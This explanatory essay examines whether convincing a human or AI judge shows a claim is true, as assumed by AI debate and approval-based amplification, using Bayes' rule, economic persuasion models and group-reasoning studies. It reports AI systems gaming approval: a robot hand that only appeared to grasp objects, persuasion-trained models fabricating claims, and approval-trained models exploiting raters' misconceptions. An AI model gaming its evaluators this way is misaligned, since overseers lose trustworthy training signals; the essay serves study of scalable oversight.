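# Does convincing a human judge show that a claim is true? The assumption behind AI debate and approval-based amplification

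## What does it mean to infer truth from conviction?

Developers train many AI systems on human judgement. A person decides whether an output is right, or which of two outputs is better, and training makes the preferred kind of output more common. When the system knows more than the person, this method depends on inferring that a claim is probably true because the person has come to accept it. Debate and approval-based amplification, two proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, both rest on some version of that inference. We can use logic and probability to work out how strong a version they need, but we need experiments to find out whether it holds for real people.

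Suppose a person with no training in biology has to choose between two conflicting statements about whether mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells, raises safety concerns. An AI adviser argues for one of the statements over three rounds, and the person may ask it questions. The person then picks the statement the adviser defended. If the exchange is part of a training run, the software records the adviser's answer as correct and adjusts the model to give more answers like it, even though nobody has checked the biology.

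In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran sessions of this kind, without the training step, on ten scientific and technological topics. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was the adviser, and the researchers assigned it the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Participants chose correctly 51.25% of the time before the conversation and 48.75% of the time after it.

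### The judge and the training signal

The judge is the person, or the AI model standing in for one, who decides whether to accept a claim or which side has won. Conviction is the judge's acceptance of a claim after hearing the case for it, whether or not the claim is true. The mirror-life example is what researchers call consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, without an opponent. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison condition in experiments, but it is also close to everyday chatbot use, where a user typically reviews a single model's answer, as *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out.

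Reward from human feedback is the wider practice of turning such verdicts into a training signal. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of short videos of simulated robots and asked them to "select the one in which better things happen". A second model learned to predict the contractors' choices, and its predictions became the robots' reward. Developers of language models now do much the same for work that no program can mark, such as creative writing or experiment design, often with another AI model doing the rating, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

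People can rate some things they could not do themselves, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In other cases, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds the condition that the supervisor should need far fewer resources than the system does.

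In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers and rewarding them according to a judge's verdict. In the version that Sam Bowman describes in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the reward depends on the judge's stated confidence, so if the judge is 75% sure of one side, that side receives a small gain and the other a small loss.

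Amplification instead makes the overseer more capable. A person who cannot answer a hard question breaks it into easier ones, asks AI models to answer those, and combines their replies into an answer. The next model then learns either to copy the assisted person's answers or, in approval-based amplification, to produce answers that person approves of.

### Four things the assumption could mean

People often state the assumption informally as "if the judge is convinced of X, then X is true." That sentence can express at least four different claims.

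Taken literally, inferring truth from conviction means assuming that whatever convinces a judge is true. A single false claim that a judge accepts refutes this assumption. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, report an example from their own informal trials. Two debaters, one of them assigned to lie, argued about whether P and BPP are probably equal. These are the classes of problems that a computer can solve efficiently without and with random numbers, respectively. The layperson who was present for the whole debate picked the liar as the honest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who did not know what the judge was thinking, never corrected the misunderstanding.

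A weaker claim is that conviction makes truth more probable. This holds only if true claims convince the judge more often than false ones do. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the judge, the kind of question and the source of the arguments. The weaker claim seems to have failed in the consultancy sessions that Carro and colleagues ran. If the adviser defended the true statement in half of the sessions, an accuracy of 48.75% means that participants accepted false advice 2.5 percentage points more often than true advice. A gap of that size is well within chance, so it is safest to say that their acceptance carried no information about the truth.

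Debate depends on the claim that a judge who hears both sides will choose the true one more often than the false one. Irving and colleagues base this on the idea that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim does not follow from how judges respond to a single adviser. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, people who heard two opposing advisers went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, although the same model arguing alone had not helped. Those debaters were following instructions and had not been trained to win. Even if truth has an advantage over falsehood in debate, when both answers on offer are false, the winner is only the more convincing of the two.

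The last possibility is that whatever an idealised judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument is true. Irving and Askell describe a similar ideal, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, as the answer people would give if they had their biases pointed out to them, all the world's knowledge to hand and unlimited time to think. For questions about what people value, they suggest that this answer could *define* what an aligned AI system should aim at, which would leave little to test. For factual questions, the claim could still be false, because whether a bridge will hold, for example, does not depend on what anyone would believe after reflection. Nobody can test the claim directly, because no judge ever hears every argument.

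Actual verdicts come much earlier than that. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge choosing a holiday destination. Bali sounds warmer than Alaska, so the judge prefers Bali. Then the judge learns that their passport will not arrive in time and switches to Alaska, until someone mentions that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge might feel sure at any of these points. Even if a fully informed judge would always be right, a verdict recorded after three rounds could still be one that further argument would reverse.

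### How much a verdict is worth

The probabilistic claim is the one that can be put into numbers, and the tool for doing so is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after conviction = odds before × (probability of conviction if true ÷ probability of conviction if false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Its denominator is the false acceptance rate, the share of false claims put to the judge that the judge accepts. A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the judge's verdict doesn't change the probability that the claim is true.

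Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If a claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the judge's acceptance raises the odds that it is true from 1:1 to 4:1, or a probability of 80%.

If only 5% of the claims are true, the same judge's acceptance raises the odds that a claim is true from 1:19 to 4:19, which is a probability of about 17%. Of 1,000 such claims, 50 are true, and the judge, who is right four times out of five, accepts 40 of them. The judge also accepts 190 of the 950 false claims, so 190 of the 230 accepted claims are false.

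In training, the starting probability is roughly the share of the model's answers to a kind of question that are right. It may well be low on the hardest questions, where supervisors most need help. It rises if the model gets better at a task during training, and a claim that the same judge accepts is then more likely to be true. To make a claim 95% probable, a judge needs a likelihood ratio of 19 if the claim starts at 50%, but 361 if it starts at 5%. In the second case, even a judge who accepted every true claim could accept no more than about one false claim in 360.

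False acceptances also do more harm in training than false rejections. Elasky and colleagues observe that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Measured rates can be a long way from 80 and 20. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges could see the picture but had no answer key. On average they accepted 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.33. When an ordinary explanation in favour of the answer came with it, they accepted 87.4% of the correct answers and 70.3% of the wrong ones, and the ratio fell to about 1.24. (Two of the 14 went the other way and rejected more of the wrong answers once they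 had an explanation.)

Cai and colleagues measured the judges' ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones separately from their readiness to accept an answer, and on average only the readiness clearly changed. Without explanations, the judges were 1.8 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one, and with explanations they were 2.4 times as likely. Their rejections therefore became better evidence that an answer was wrong, but their acceptances, which a training process relies on when it treats accepted answers as correct, became worse evidence that an answer was right.

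### Claims chosen because they convince

The explanations in that experiment were whatever a model wrote when asked. Training for approval adds selection, because the model learns to say what judges accept. Suppose that this raises the rate at which the judge is convinced from 80% to 98% for true claims, and from 20% to 90% for false ones. The judge now accepts more true claims, but the likelihood ratio has dropped from 4 to about 1.09. At even prior odds, a claim that convinces the judge has about a 52% probability of being true.

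| Source of the rates | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Likelihood ratio | Probability after conviction, starting from 50% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, ordinary claims | 80% | 20% | 4.00 | 80% | 17% |
| Cai and colleagues, no explanation | 76.7% | 57.6% | 1.33 | 57% | 7% |
| Cai and colleagues, plain explanation | 87.4% | 70.3% | 1.24 | 55% | 6% |
| Invented, claims selected for persuasiveness | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 52% | 5% |

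Selection can do this to a previously reliable judge because a likelihood ratio measured on ordinary claims is a ratio of averages, while training favors the claims the judge is most likely to accept. Imagine a question to which a model could give one true answer, which the judge accepts 80% of the time, or any of ten false ones. The judge accepts nine of the false answers 12% of the time each. The tenth fits a mistaken belief of the judge's, who accepts it 92% of the time. The average for the false answers is 20%, so a researcher who tested the judge on randomly drawn answers would report the same 80% and 20% as in the earlier example. But a model rewarded for acceptance will settle on the answer that is accepted 92% of the time, and every answer the judge then accepts on this question will be false.

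An early example involved a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp objects while human evaluators watched it on a screen. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* recounts that the robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint and could not judge depth. They were using a sensible cue, since a hand that seems to be holding something in ordinary footage usually is, but training had found a position where the hand seemed to hold the object and didn't. The developers solved that particular problem by adding visual cues for depth. The robot need not have intended to deceive anyone. Irving and Askell note that a system that learns from human verdicts may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best.

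An early experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how selecting the evidence concentrates a judge's errors. Their judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. With random pixels, its mistakes were scattered across the digits. When two agents took turns picking the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong one, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The judge still did much better overall than with random pixels, since an honest agent chose half of what it saw, but most of its remaining errors were ones the dishonest agent had sought out.

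Language models trained to persuade can learn to fabricate claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play the prosecutor in historical cases from London's Old Bailey. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the model moved an AI juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. When the juror began with a 10% belief in guilt, making 0.9 the largest possible shift, training raised one model's average shift from 0.49 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Because the prosecutor always argued for guilt, these figures do not show separately how often true and false claims convinced the juror. Some honest methods, such as logical appeals, were also associated with larger shifts, and the reward for a given shift was the same whichever method produced it.

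A case can also mislead without containing a false statement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* raises the possibility that a judge verifies the right proposition from truthful evidence but still adopts an interpretation that the speaker chose for strategic reasons.

Selection can also make conviction better evidence of truth. If the easiest way to convince a particular judge is to be right and show it, training will select for that too, and the same 80% and 20% might become 98% and 5%. Starting from even odds, the judge's conviction would then support a probability of about 95% that the claim is true. Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge becomes more reliable by following and checking arguments they could never have invented, while debaters can exploit a weak judge's biases. Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold of ability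 separates the two outcomes, but they admit that this is only an intuition and say that nobody knows which side of it people fall on.

A trial on ordinary claims measures only the judge's average error over the claims in that trial. Zhang and colleagues distinguish average error over a set of tasks from a limit on how often the judge accepts false claims, whatever the speaker says. Only the limit still holds once a speaker has been trained to convince the judge.

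## When does argument lead listeners to the truth?

Philosophers in ancient Greece disagreed about whether the person who wins an argument is usually right. In Plato's *Gorgias* (in a 1925 translation), Socrates asks Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, what an orator gives an audience. Gorgias agrees that persuasion can produce either knowledge or mere belief, and that only belief can be false. An orator in a law court produces only belief, because nobody could teach so many people about such important matters so quickly. Gorgias also accepts that an orator can be more convincing than a doctor about medicine, but only to people who know no medicine. If that is right, agreement is the weakest evidence that a claim is true when it comes from the listeners who most need an expert's help.

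Plato's student Aristotle was more optimistic. In his lectures on rhetoric, he says that people have a good natural sense for what is true, and that true and just claims tend to prevail over their opposites. When a court decides wrongly, he blames the speakers on the right side for arguing badly, which is one of his reasons for teaching rhetoric. So he is describing a tendency that a skilled speaker on the wrong side can overcome.

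In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood". He wrote that history is full of truths that persecutors suppressed, sometimes for centuries. Mill was writing about force, and his case for free discussion does not need truth to win every time. It starts from the point that anyone who silences an opinion because they are sure it is false assumes they cannot be wrong. Someone could agree with Mill that open discussion is the best way to find errors and still expect the wrong side to win many discussions.

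### When the speaker chooses the evidence

A speaker can mislead an audience without lying, by choosing which truths to tell. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can make only true statements but can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is evidence of a diamond because boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have the stamp. But if boxes have enough signs of this kind, an arguer who mentions only the favourable ones could apparently make the buyer believe anything.

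The buyer can avoid this by asking how the arguer chose which signs to mention. Suppose half of all boxes contain a diamond. There are ten possible signs, each appearing on 60% of boxes with diamonds and 40% of empty boxes, independently of the others. The arguer truthfully reports three favourable signs. The right conclusion depends on how the arguer selected those three.

| How the arguer chose the three signs | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a diamond |
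|---|---|---|
| Picked three of the ten at random before looking, and found all three on the box | 3.38 | 77% |
| Searched until three favourable signs turned up, then stopped | 1.19 | 54% |
| Reported every favourable sign on the box | 0.20 | 16% |

A buyer who ignores how the arguer chose the signs will estimate a 77% chance of diamonds in all three cases. That is far too high in the second case, because an arguer who searches for three favourable signs can find them on 99% of boxes with diamonds and 83% of empty ones. In the third case, the buyer should think diamonds less likely after hearing three true statements in the box's favour, because the arguer's silence about the other seven signs means they are missing.

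To make this correction, the buyer must know which procedure the arguer followed. One reader commented on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that the real question is which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers typically apply to what they tell us. We often have only a rough idea of those filters.

An earlier essay in the same series, *The Bottom Line*, compares the arguer with a curious inquirer, who examines the boxes before writing down an 85% probability that a particular one holds the diamond. The inquirer's conclusion depends on what the boxes look like, while the arguer's depends on which owner paid more and so is evidence only of that. A good case from the arguer can still be evidence about the diamond, because some false claims are hard to argue for. In the table's second row it is very weak evidence, because a good case was almost as easy to find for an empty box.

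### A rational judge and a biased investigation

Knowing exactly how a speaker chose the evidence does not fully protect a listener. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor always wants a guilty verdict, while the judge wants the correct one. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, but must by law report the full outcome. The judge knows all of this, reasons perfectly, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

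Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation revealed the whole truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

Out of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty. The investigation points to guilt for all 300 of them and for 300 of the 700 innocent defendants, and it clears the other 400. When the judge hears that the evidence points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is therefore 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a judge at 50% does what the prosecutor prefers. Without this assumption, the prosecutor can still tip the balance by clearing one or two more innocent defendants. The judge convicts 600 defendants, half of whom are innocent.

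The judge reasons correctly. The evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of guilt, which raises the probability of guilt from 30% to 50%. But the judge is right about 700 of the 1,000 defendants, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The evidence changed 600 verdicts without improving the judge's accuracy.

Bayes' rule cannot prevent this, because it only requires the judge's beliefs to average out to the starting probability. The judge sees a 50% chance of guilt in 60% of cases and no chance in the other 40%, which averages to 30%. Within that constraint, the prosecutor can choose how to distribute the judge's doubts. The best plan is to mix innocent people in with the guilty until the judge is only just willing to convict, and to leave no doubt in the cases where the judge acquits, so all 400 acquitted defendants are certainly innocent.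 Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that when the speaker has designed the evidence optimally and the listener still takes the action the speaker likes least, the listener can be certain that it is the right one.

A judge with a stricter standard forces the prosecutor to produce better evidence. If the judge required a 90% probability of guilt, the prosecutor's best investigation would lead to about 333 guilty verdicts in 1,000 cases, of which 33 would be wrong. The investigation would have to clear 20 out of every 21 innocent people, giving a likelihood ratio of 21. The prosecutor also has an advantage because the judge has only two options. If the prosecutor's reward rose in direct proportion to the judge's estimate of guilt, no investigation design would increase the average reward, because the judge's estimate would always average 30%.

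Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption that the prosecutor reports everything by pointing to American law, which obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the defendant, and to medical journals, which require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. They also show that the result still holds if the prosecutor may withhold some findings, as long as the judge can verify what the prosecutor reports and knows which investigation took place. Such a judge counts any gap in the report against the prosecutor. A judge who does not know which investigation took place is in the position of the buyer who does not know how the clever arguer chose the three signs.

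### What an opponent adds

Many people expect competition between opposing sides, as in court, to bring out the facts. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined that expectation for cases in which the parties can offer verifiable information, and found that competition is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes not enough.

To see why it might be unnecessary, imagine a used-car seller with an inspector's certificate that scores the car from 1 to 10. The seller can show or hide the certificate but cannot forge one. A seller with a score of 10 will show it. A buyer who sees no certificate can then infer that the score is at most 9, so a seller with a 9 does better by showing it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, so a sufficiently suspicious buyer learns the score without anyone else's help. But this buyer has to know that the certificate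 exists and that the seller wants a high price. Milgrom and Roberts therefore require a listener who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the facts that matter and about what the speaker wants.

Most listeners are less well prepared than that, and for them competition alone does not generally bring out everything relevant. Milgrom and Roberts found that it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a rival dealer has a copy of the certificate and gains if the buyer walks away. A score that hurts one dealer helps the other, who will want the buyer to see it, so the buyer can simply look at what they are shown. The listener then needs much less prior knowledge and suspicion, and in some cases none.

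Each part of that arrangement matters. If the second dealer is selling the same model, both dealers lose when the buyer hears that its brakes are faulty, so neither will mention it. If only the first dealer can get the certificate, the rival can't show it to the buyer, who must again interpret the first dealer's silence. And if anyone can forge a certificate, the buyer may see a 10 from one dealer and a 2 from the other and be unable to tell which is real.

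Presenting evidence can be burdensome even when the evidence is verifiable. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that in such cases each party may disclose less because it expects the other to disclose more. An additional speaker can then leave the listener worse off. When hiding or falsifying information is burdensome instead, they find the opposite pattern under some conditions, with one party's openness encouraging the other's.

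The prosecutor poses a harder problem than the car seller, because the prosecutor decides which evidence gets created. The judge already understands the results perfectly, so an opponent who could only comment on them would not help much. The opponent must also be able to investigate. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, study several speakers who can each order any test they like, including tests that depend on the results of the other speakers' tests. They show that more competition then tends to increase the amount of information revealed.

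We can see how by adding a defence lawyer who wants as many acquittals as possible across all 1,000 cases. The prosecutor's investigation has put 600 people under suspicion, of whom 300 are guilty. The defence orders a further test that proves the guilt of six of them and reveals nothing about the rest. Of the remaining 594 people, 294 are guilty, which is slightly under half, so the judge acquits all 594. The prosecutor can respond with a test that clears 12 of the innocent, which puts the remaining 582 back above the threshold. Until the judge knows which defendants are guilty, one side or the other can always gain by ordering another test.

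If the defence can't afford its own tests, or can order only one particular kind, the process stops early and the judge may still return many wrong verdicts. It can also stop early for less obvious reasons. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, had people play both versions of the game in a laboratory. With one speaker, the speakers chose tests that revealed only part of the truth and the listeners followed their suggestions, as Kamenica and Gentzkow had predicted. With two speakers competing in turn, the listeners received more information in total, but still much less than the whole truth, even though the theory predicted full revelation.

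### Can people recognise a sound argument?

The listeners in these economic models draw the right conclusion from whatever they see, but real listeners often don't. Psychologists have therefore studied whether people can tell a sound argument from an unsound one. They have mostly used what Laughlin and Ellis called intellective problems, which have an answer that can be shown to be correct using mathematics, logic or the meanings of words.

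Groups do surprisingly well on such problems. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) cites an experiment by Moshman and Geil on a well-known logic puzzle that only 10% to 20% of people solve alone. When people discussed it in small groups, 70% to 80% got it right. Usually "truth wins", meaning that if one member has the right answer, the whole group adopts it. But people with the right answer tend to be more confident, so the others might just be following the person who sounds most certain.

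Trouche and colleagues designed four experiments to separate the two explanations. In the first, 42 students in Paris worked on three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. After each answer, the student read an earlier participant's argument, printed without any sign of how confident that person had been. Students changed their minds in 18 of the 40 cases where they had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, and in none of the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

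The second experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't then Paul is looking at her. Most people say you can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married. Of the 166 online participants who gave this wrong answer, 65 switched after reading an argument for the right one, and the most confident were no less likely to switch. None of the 19 who had solved the puzzle changed their minds.

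Trouche and colleagues tested whether the winning argument merely sounded clever. They changed the question so that the same argument now supported a wrong answer. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded.

These figures suggest a false acceptance rate close to zero, but only among people who had already worked out the answer. A judge who needs an expert's help is more like the participants who started out wrong, most of whom stayed wrong after reading a sound argument. In another version of the experiment, everyone read one argument for each side. Five of the 55 participants had the right answer beforehand and 26 had it afterwards. That is a large improvement, but more than half were still wrong, even though the puzzle's solution can be explained in one sentence.

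Face-to-face discussion worked better in the third experiment, where Swiss students worked on the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. The share of correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups where at least one member had solved it, the group adopted the right answer. In five of those groups, a single student had to win over others who all agreed on the same wrong answer, and in four, the most confident member had it wrong. Many of the students could then solve new puzzles with the same structure, so they had probably understood the argument rather than just deferred to a classmate.

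Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found a similar effect in larger groups. A correct but counterintuitive answer spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

The fourth experiment, with 151 French ten-year-olds, included a problem on which the right answer often failed to prevail. A stamp collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for more than it sold for feels like a loss. The right answer prevailed in only 8 of the 13 groups where someone had found it, compared with 14 of 15 on the other two problems. Confidence also seems to have mattered much more on the stamp problem than on the others. Trouche and colleagues suggest that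 the children who got it right could add up the sums but couldn't explain what was wrong with the other answer.

That fits Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for a demonstrable problem. The person with the right answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the others need to know enough to recognise a correct solution. When the second condition fails, discussion can make answers worse. This happened in an earlier study by Levin and Druyan, who asked schoolchildren a physics question that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, which the children had probably never learnt. Trouche and colleagues think that, given what the children knew, there may have been better arguments for the wrong answer.

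Adults can also follow a confident partner into a mistake. Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs chose the right answer, but when the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs chose the wrong one. Some of the less confident partners may have guessed the right answer and so had no argument for it.

Recognising a truth may also be harder than spotting an error. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked groups of four people, and sets of four people working alone, to work out a hidden rule from examples. The groups were as good as the best of the four individuals at avoiding hypotheses that the evidence had ruled out, but only as good as the second best at finding the correct rule. A group can discard a hypothesis as soon as one member points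 to an example that contradicts it, but several rules may fit all the examples so far.

The people in these discussions were also trying to get the answer right. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, groups seem to benefit most from discussion when their members disagree but have a common interest in the outcome. A child who was wrong about the stamp collector believed the answer they gave and had nothing to gain by defending it after seeing the mistake, whereas the clever arguer and the prosecutor would still have every reason to defend their side.

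## How does approval-based amplification depend on the judge, and how does it fail?

Approval-based amplification also has a judge, the person who rates the model's answers with help from AI, even though it has no opposing sides. The training works only to the extent that this person gives true answers higher ratings than false ones.

Suppose a manager has an hour to list all the clauses in a 300-page contract that let a supplier raise its prices. That isn't long enough to read the contract, so the manager splits it into 100 three-page sections, asks an AI model which clauses in each section affect the price, and combines the replies into a list. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes this arrangement as Amp(M), a human who answers a question with access to a model M.

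Developers then train M to produce by itself what the manager produced with its help. One query to the new model replaces an hour of the manager's time and 100 queries to the old model. In the next round the manager consults the new model, so an hour is now enough for a question about 100 contracts. If every round works, the questions get harder while the manager still spends an hour on each. M can also take the manager's place in some cases, for instance when it is confident.

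### Copying an answer or winning approval

In imitative amplification, the manager writes a list, and training reduces the difference between that list and the model's. In approval-based amplification, the model writes the list, the manager checks it with the model's help, and training raises the manager's rating. For a question q, the two aims are:

imitation: make M's answer to q as close as possible to Amp(M)'s answer to q

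approval: make Amp(M)'s rating of M's answer to q as high as possible

Approval-based amplification assumes, at the rating step, that an answer is true if it convinces the judge. The software treats a list as good because the manager approved it, although nobody has read the whole contract.

A model trained by imitation can learn mistakes too, because the manager will sometimes overlook a clause. But the manager writes the list without seeing the model's version, so the model can't raise its score by making a bad list look good. The manager still has to decide whether to believe the model's replies about individual sections, but the model learned to give those replies by copying what people would have answered, and nobody selected them for being easy to believe.

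Approval is attractive because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Suppose the model finds an indirect price clause that the manager missed. Training by imitation would mark it down for departing from the manager's list, but training by approval lets it point to the clause and score higher. This is an advantage if the manager can confirm the point by reading the clause. If the manager can't, training rewards whichever explanation sounds right.

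### Where each kind of training leads

If imitation worked perfectly, M would answer every question as a human with access to M would. M would then be equivalent to a person who can pass subquestions to copies of themselves, who can pass further subquestions to their own copies, without limit. Christiano named this imaginary tree of people HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Hubinger points out that reaching it exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

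HCH can be wrong because the people in it make honest mistakes, and because some problems may need a flash of insight that dividing them into smaller questions can't reproduce. Hubinger defends HCH by arguing that we at least know the end point of training, which is people answering questions under instructions we have chosen, so we can reason about whether it would be safe.

Critics reply that human society also consists of people and often does things that no intelligent individual would choose. A tree of people could run a computer program that none of them understands, if each person carried out one trivial step. Hubinger would tell the people in the tree not to do this and accepts that the tree might then be less capable. He thinks a carefully instructed HCH is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be dangerous.

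Approval-based amplification trains for approval in every round. The manager who rates a list gets help from a model trained to win approval, and the people who rated that model's answers had the same kind of help. The process ends in a tree where models trained to win approval sit between each person and the next, so its answers can differ from the ones HCH would rate most highly. Developers could get those answers if they first built a good copy of HCH and only then trained a second model to win its approval.

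Hubinger thinks people's approval can very probably be gamed, and if so, such a tree isn't safe. Near the bottom, a model might give someone the false answer that section 40 contains only definitions. If that person believes it, a model higher up can use the answer to support an incomplete list. The manager could try to catch the omission by asking about section 40, but the reply would come from a model that had also learned to give answers people accept. Misleading answers can therefore enter at every level and weaken the checks on the answers above them.

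### How accepted errors add up

A long chain of answers is fragile even if no model has learned to game anybody. Suppose each of the manager's 100 sub-answers has a 1% chance of being false and getting past the manager. That would happen if one sub-answer in ten were false and the manager had a false acceptance rate of 10%. A single missed or invented clause makes the list wrong, so all 100 sub-answers have to be right. If the errors are independent:

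probability of a wrong list = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To reduce this to 5%, the manager could let through only about one false answer in every 2,000 sub-answers. A few errors would hardly matter in some other tasks, such as finding the average length of a clause.

Repetition helps when errors are random. Three teams could handle each section, and the manager could keep the majority answer. If each team is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of them will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. The risk of a wrong list then falls from 63% to about 3%.

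Repetition doesn't help in the same way against errors that training has selected. A model rewarded for approval might learn to say that a clause tying prices to an index can't raise prices, because people believe it. Three people who share this misconception will all accept the claim, so the majority will be wrong. The model can make the same claim wherever such a clause appears, including in contracts that nobody had seen when the company measured its 1% error rate.

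A shared misconception isn't necessarily worse than scattered mistakes. If all of the manager's errors fell in the same 1% of contracts, 99% of the lists would be right. The misconception becomes much worse once training searches for it and steers answers towards it.

As with the robot hand, the model need not be trying to deceive anyone. *Confucianism in AI Alignment* gives a human parallel, a company whose imperfect rules for choosing managers favour people who unintentionally exploit them.

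One bad answer can also affect the people who read it. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, considers inputs that could turn an overseer against the task, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. A corrupted overseer might pass the same input on to others. With more copies of the overseer, at least one is more likely to encounter such an input, so adding teams to catch random errors could make this problem worse. Imitation doesn't remove the danger, since people in HCH read one another's answers too.

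Christiano proposes protecting overseers by limiting what each one can read to a fixed set of possible inputs and verifying that nothing in the set would corrupt them. Saunders reports Christiano's guess that 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ probably unsafe, which correspond to roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. A manager who could see only ten words at a time couldn't read a section of the contract, or notice that a definition in one section changes the meaning of a clause in another. The manager would have to break the whole job into tiny explicit steps, and people can't always break down what they know that way. After working through these requirements, Saunders was more nervous about whether the approach would work.

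### Can approval be repaired?

One possible fix is for the manager to write a list first and then rate how closely the model's list matches it. Approval would then mean agreement with an answer the model hadn't influenced. Hubinger is sceptical because the manager still sees the model's answer, which could change how the manager thinks about the rating.

Suppose the manager has listed four clauses. The model lists three of them and adds a note that the fourth doesn't count because it only adjusts for inflation. A manager who only compares the lists will mark the model down, but one who finds the note convincing may decide that the lists agree in substance and give full marks, even if the note is wrong. So the repair works only if the manager ignores the model's reasons.

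But a manager who ignores the model's reasons will also mark it down for correctly finding a fifth clause, and approval then has no advantage over imitation. Developers could have a program compare the lists so that the manager never sees the model's answer, but that is imitative amplification. The program would also need a reliable way to check whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

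Defenders of approval reply that imitation may not avoid the problem either. Some hard problems have no known breakdown into easier ones. A person in the tree who faces such a problem might ask for a search through thousands of possible answers to find the one they would rate highest. A model that imitated this person perfectly would be searching for approval, with the same risk of finding an answer that fools the rater. Hubinger would forbid searches of this kind. But it may be difficult to write rules that exclude the dangerous searches and still let the system solve hard problems. Some people who make this objection would still use approval only when they couldn't use imitation.

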